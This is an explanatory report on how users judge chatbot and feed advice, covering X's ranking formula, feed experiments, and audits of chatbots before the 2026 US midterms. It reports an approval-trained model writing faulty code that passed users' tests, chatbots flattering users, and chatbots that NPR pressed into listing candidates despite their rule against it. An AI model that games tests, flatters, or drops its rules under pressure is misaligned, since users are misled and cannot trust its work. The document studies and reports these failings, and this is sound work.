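Users are most likely to learn which adviser to believe when they soon find out the right answer and luck has little effect on the result. Arithmetic, directions, recipes and simple computer programs come closest to meeting these conditions. A program, for example, runs or crashes within minutes, and the user knows which chatbot wrote it. But users see only the faults that their own tests reveal, and the model that Wen and colleagues trained to win approval wrote faulty programs that passed such tests.

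Sports results and share prices are also known quickly, but they depend far more on luck. Someone who follows a few tips can easily credit the wrong adviser, and an unpopular provider has little to lose by making bold predictions that contradict those of the most popular one. Public records of hundreds of scored forecasts are a better guide here than any one user's experience.

Shoppers find out whether they like what they bought, but rarely whether they would have preferred something else. A reader who enjoys a sponsored e-book has no reason to suspect the chatbot that recommended it. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary and career advice often come late, and that many other things affect whether a job application or a business decision succeeds. Questions about history, politics and personal relationships may never get a clear answer.

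Competition alone does little to reward accuracy in these subjects, so someone has to measure it and tell users the results. Testers can do this for the factual parts of financial and health advice, as Which? did with its money questions, but they can't score a chatbot's opinion on which party would govern better or who was to blame for an argument.

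## Field evidence from recommendation feeds and from voters who use chatbots

Most experiments on AI advice pay people to talk to a chatbot for a few minutes. Researchers have more evidence from ordinary use of recommendation feeds, such as those on X, Facebook and YouTube, which have competed for attention for more than a decade. A feed makes no arguments of its own, but it affects what people read and watch, and its provider earns more when they stay longer.

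### How a feed ranks posts

A chronological feed shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. Large platforms usually rank posts by predicted engagement instead:

1. The platform gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
2. A model that has learned from past behaviour estimates how likely this user is to like each post, reply to it, repost it or linger on it.
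3. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
4. The posts with the highest totals go to the top, and the user's reactions become new training data.

In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would spend at least two minutes on a tweet (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). In the code that Twitter published that spring, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply had a weight of 13.5. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. The photo scores 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 13.5, or about 0.12. If a post insulting the user's favourite politician has a 1% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, it scores about 0.55 and appears first. The formula also subtracted points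 for the chance that the user would report a post or ask to see less like it, but an angry reply counted as much as a friendly one.

Approval training also rewards a reaction the provider can easily record. Neither a reply nor a thumbs-up is good evidence that the user learned something true.

### What users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues studied the effect of this ranking in February 2023, a few months before Twitter became X. For 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet. The tweets the algorithm picked were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile to the user's political opponents (by 0.24). They also left users with a slightly worse opinion of those opponents.

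Overall, users liked the tweets the algorithm chose slightly better than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked the political tweets it chose less (by 0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to what people wanted to read about politics.

Ranking posts by what users say they want can reduce how much they see from political opponents. Milli and colleagues built each user a feed of the ten tweets that the user valued most. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from political opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. The new feed was more flattering, much as a chatbot can become when it learns from ratings. Each feed drew on only about 20 tweets,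 half of them picked for engagement, so it may have lacked civil tweets from opponents that users would have welcomed.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

The audit recorded immediate reactions to individual tweets. To find out whether a feed changes people's attitudes, researchers have to alter it for a while and compare those users' attitudes with a control group's.

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues altered people's X feeds without the platform's cooperation, as reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that sent each person's feed to an AI model. The model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and marked a post as hostile if it expressed at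 least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week moved hostile posts down in some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100, while people who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American polarisation, which makes it sound larger than a shift of two points in a hundred. They measured the effects a day after the experiment ended, and the results only narrowly reached statistical significance. Anger and sadness also changed while people were using the feed, but not in the final survey.

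The extension removed about 91% of the hostile posts people would have seen, yet they used X about as much as before. So X might be able to show fewer hostile posts without losing many users, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest loss.

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested X's own feed algorithm (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, chosen at random. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could study switching the algorithm on separately from switching it off.

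Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's political views to the right. Of the people who switched, 41% lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 4.7 points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans care about, such as immigration. An index of all these views moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right. The change seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

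Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on views. Neither change affected which party people supported or how warmly they felt towards each party.

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics working with Meta also replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their attitudes and polarisation didn't detectably change. Related experiments that reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts didn't detectably change attitudes either.

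Researchers have tested YouTube's recommendations on a site that imitates it. They showed people real videos about a policy issue and made the recommendations beside them either balanced or slanted to one side. In four experiments from 2025, the slanted recommendations had little effect on people's opinions about the policy. Milli and colleagues add that people often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, so people may blame the recommendations too much.

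The table counts people in both the treatment and control groups.

| | People | Length | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, fewer hostile posts | 727 | 7 days | 2.1 points warmer towards the other party |
| X, more hostile posts | 529 | 7 days | 2.5 points colder towards the other party |
| X, algorithm switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| X, algorithm switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | None detected |
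| Facebook and Instagram, algorithm switched off | More than 20,000 on each | 3 months | None detected |
| Imitation of YouTube, slanted recommendations | Nearly 9,000 | Short sessions | Little or none |

### Why the results differ

Switching an algorithm off doesn't necessarily undo what it did. If X's algorithm shows a user posts by a conservative activist and the user follows that activist, the activist's posts will also appear in the user's chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, and that the share of posts from such accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off mostly kept following the same accounts.

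This could also explain why the Facebook and Instagram experiments found so little, since their participants had used the algorithm for years before the researchers turned it off. But the experiments would also have found little if the algorithm had never affected participants' views. Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether fit the explanation somewhat better. Deactivating Facebook accounts reduced political polarisation in 2018. In 2020 it reduced reported votes for Trump relative to those for his opponent, although that result fell short of the researchers' own threshold for significance.

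Switching X's algorithm off had no effect, and sample size can't explain why, because that part of the experiment had three times as many participants as the part that switched it on. But the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may have reacted differently to new content. The results held when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded ones, such as a wish to be in control.

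The results also depend on which outcome is measured. Gauthier and colleagues found shifts in views on current events, which people may still be forming, but not in party loyalty. Piccardi and colleagues did change how people felt about the other party, but they targeted the very posts most likely to affect those feelings. X's algorithm made a milder change, raising the share of conservative posts by about 3 percentage points and the share of liberal posts by 1 point, while cutting posts from news organisations by more than half.

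Platforms also change over time. In 2023, X had a new owner and an unusually political audience. Meta made emergency changes to Facebook around the 2020 election to slow the spread of misinformation, so the algorithm that researchers switched off may have promoted less of it than usual.

All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left everyone else's unchanged. If politicians and newspapers write angrier posts because the algorithm rewards them, both the treatment and control groups see those posts, so comparing the two groups doesn't reveal the effect. Most of the experiments also measured attitudes, not accuracy. A user who comes to think that immigration matters more than healthcare, for example, hasn't become more or less correct.

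### How many voters consult chatbots

Surveys before the November 2026 US midterm elections gave different figures for how many people used chatbots to prepare for them. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults told the Pew Research Center they used chatbots for this purpose. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults in mid-October, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). *Voters Are Turning to ChatGPT for Election Advice* (Tech Times UK, 2026) cites a September survey by a foundation for political consultants, in which about one in five voters said they consulted chatbots for news about elections and voting. In May, 15% of 1,892 registered voters said they planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (Caucus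 AI, 2026).

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the survey questions. Pew asked all adults about one election, while the consultants' foundation asked voters about election news in general. Some people who plan to ask a chatbot also never do. Many others see AI answers without looking for them. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites another Pew finding that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries above their search results.

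Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week before the election. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting. In about 0.01%, or roughly one election conversation in fifty, users asked whom or what to vote for. On Election Day, the share about elections or voting passed 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

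Other data also suggest that voters mostly want facts. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes research by Jonathan Nagler of New York University on queries to Grok and ChatGPT. Between 5% and 18% of the queries were political, depending on the data, and factual questions far outnumbered requests for a judgement.

People were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding on judges and ballot measures than on well-known races. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles County voter facing dozens of local contests, sent Claude a photo of her ballot and asked how she should vote, which Claude at first declined to answer. Voters like her have few settled opinions about such contests, and in laboratory experiments AI had its largest effect on a little-known ballot measure. Chatbots may therefore influence judicial elections more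 than presidential ones.

### Factual errors about voting

Voting deadlines and polling rules have right answers, so auditors can check what chatbots say about them. Their estimates of the error rate range from zero to more than a third:

- States United, an American group that works on elections, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries. In late 2025 it found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. In early 2026 it found none in 402 answers.
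- Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that most answers about when, where and how to vote, and who was eligible, were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, Bode and Groome report.
- Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers seven AI products. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting procedures were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.
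- Forum AI tested four chatbots on news questions. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

Each group asked different questions, and registration rules change less often than the news, so these figures don't show that chatbots got worse during 2026. States United asked about six states in its first round and three in its second, so easier questions may explain part of the improvement it found.

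Innovating for the Public Good found that Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. Anthropic objected that some of the testing used its service for developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The group replied that its own comparison had found similar answers on Claude's website, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). The seven products gave a refusal, an error message or no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

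An answer without errors can still leave out something the voter needs. In States United's second round, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates for governor in 88.9% of its answers, mostly because it failed to track all the candidates in a crowded Arizona race. Someone who relied on such a list might never hear of a candidate they would have preferred. ChatGPT mentioned a state's official election website in only 39.4% of all its answers.

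When voters asked who was winning a race, all the products that Innovating for the Public Good tested commonly cited prediction markets, so when several chatbots gave the same answer, they may just have been repeating the same market price.

### Recommending a candidate

Most large providers train their chatbots not to tell people how to vote. The American broadcaster NPR tested how well this works by posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI all declined to recommend candidates when NPR first asked. NPR then pressed them, mostly by saying that the voter was in a hurry. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates to consider, but none gave the independent a list.

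OpenAI said the test was designed to provoke such answers and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said Claude's lists were responses to the criteria in NPR's prompts. Both points are reasonable, and Bot Mutiny notes that the test used only a few prompts in one state. But a busy voter might also say they were in a hurry, so NPR's method wasn't an especially hard test of the rule.

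A recommendation can be good advice. A voter who cares most about abortion rights, for example, may be glad to learn which candidates share their view. The Dutch Data Protection Authority tested whether chatbots could match voters with parties before the Netherlands' general election in October 2025. It gave four chatbots the views of invented voters and compared the results with those of established Dutch voting guides, which match people's answers to the parties' positions.

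In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first, and one chatbot did so more than 80% of the time. They hardly ever put some smaller parties first, even when the voter's views matched those parties' positions. The regulator warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice.

This bias was serious, but it was not a general slant to the left or right, since the two parties are fierce opponents. The chatbots may have recommended the parties that appeared most often in their training data. A left-wing voter and a right-wing voter could each get a plausible answer and never notice that a smaller party suited them better. The problem may be less severe in American elections, where most voters choose between two main candidates, than in the Netherlands, which has many parties.

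### Political slant as users see it

Users can't easily check whether a chatbot is politically neutral, but they still form opinions about it. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 AI models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned left, although Republicans saw a stronger slant.

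Opponents agree on this, so it is more than a partisan complaint. But their agreement doesn't measure accuracy, because people may hear a slant in a true statement that one party dislikes. Users can also miss a slant that favours them. In the experiments on political flattery, people thought chatbots that agreed with them were unbiased. Adam Johnson, a West Virginian who spent hours discussing his ballot with ChatGPT, was more alert to this. He called the chatbot "a people pleaser" that would speak well of whatever he leaned towards, Tech Times UK reports.

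Judgements of slant, errors of fact and recommendations can lead to different conclusions about the same chatbot. For example, a chatbot can give the wrong registration deadline in a neutral tone, or refuse to name a candidate while describing the issues in one party's language.

### What records of use can't show

Suppose a survey found that people who consulted a chatbot about a ballot measure voted yes more often than people who didn't. The chatbot might have persuaded them, but people who consult chatbots tend to be younger and may already have favoured the measure. Records of their conversations wouldn't show which explanation is right, because they don't show how the same people would have voted after reading a leaflet or asking a friend instead.

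The provider's intentions are just as hard to infer. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023, when Elon Musk owned the company, but earlier research had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before he bought it. The tilt could come from an owner's wishes or from a ranking formula that rewards whatever gets the most replies. Owners have sometimes changed a chatbot's political answers openly, as Musk did with Grok, but in most cases there is no such public evidence.

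A chatbot's slant can also come from outsiders. NPR reported that campaigns and influence operations now write web pages in the hope that chatbots will repeat them. A chatbot may therefore repeat a campaign's claims even though its provider has no wish to help that campaign.

Asking an AI about its provider's motives reveals little about them. When Google's AI replaced its written summaries of election information with lists of links, States United asked it why. It replied that the change would improve accuracy and help make AI search more profitable. States United considers the mention of money notable, but a language model can produce a plausible business reason without information about what Google's managers decided.

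### Effects on votes and purchases

No published study appears to have measured how a commercial chatbot in ordinary use changes people's votes. The closest experiments use chatbots that researchers built for the purpose. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes one with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign. Some used an AI guide based on information from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopaedia of American politics, and others used whatever source they preferred. Those with the AI guide chose candidates who matched their policy preferences more closely and reported less hostility towards the other party.

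This suggests that a carefully designed chatbot can help people vote for what they want. It provides little evidence about ChatGPT or Grok, which draw on the whole web and whose providers have other aims. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher used a similar design around California's 2024 referendums, comparing people who used a chatbot with access to the official voter guide to a control group who used an ordinary digital guide. According to the University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?*, another team has built CivicChats, which helps people think through ballot measures, and has begun to test whether it improves their understanding and reasoning.

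Researchers could instead give a random half of their participants a commercial chatbot, but they would need about 78,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting a one-point change in a close two-way vote. Asking participants beforehand how they intended to vote would reduce that number considerably. Ballots are secret, so the researchers would also have to trust what participants said afterwards about how they had voted.

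Purchases are easier to track. In 2023 and 2024, a large online retailer ran randomized trials of AI features, including a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought. Sales rose by 0% to 16.3%, depending on the feature, according to Lu Fang, Zhe Yuan and colleagues. These results show that AI tools can increase a real shop's sales, but not whether shoppers got better products or overpaid. The sales records from ChatGPT's advertisers don't show this either, and they leave out people whom ChatGPT talked out of buying anything.

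Companies that run general chatbots could learn much more. OpenAI already tests different versions of its models on some users and records who comes back. It could ask those users a month later whether they were still happy with a savings account or had returned a phone, and compare the answers across versions.
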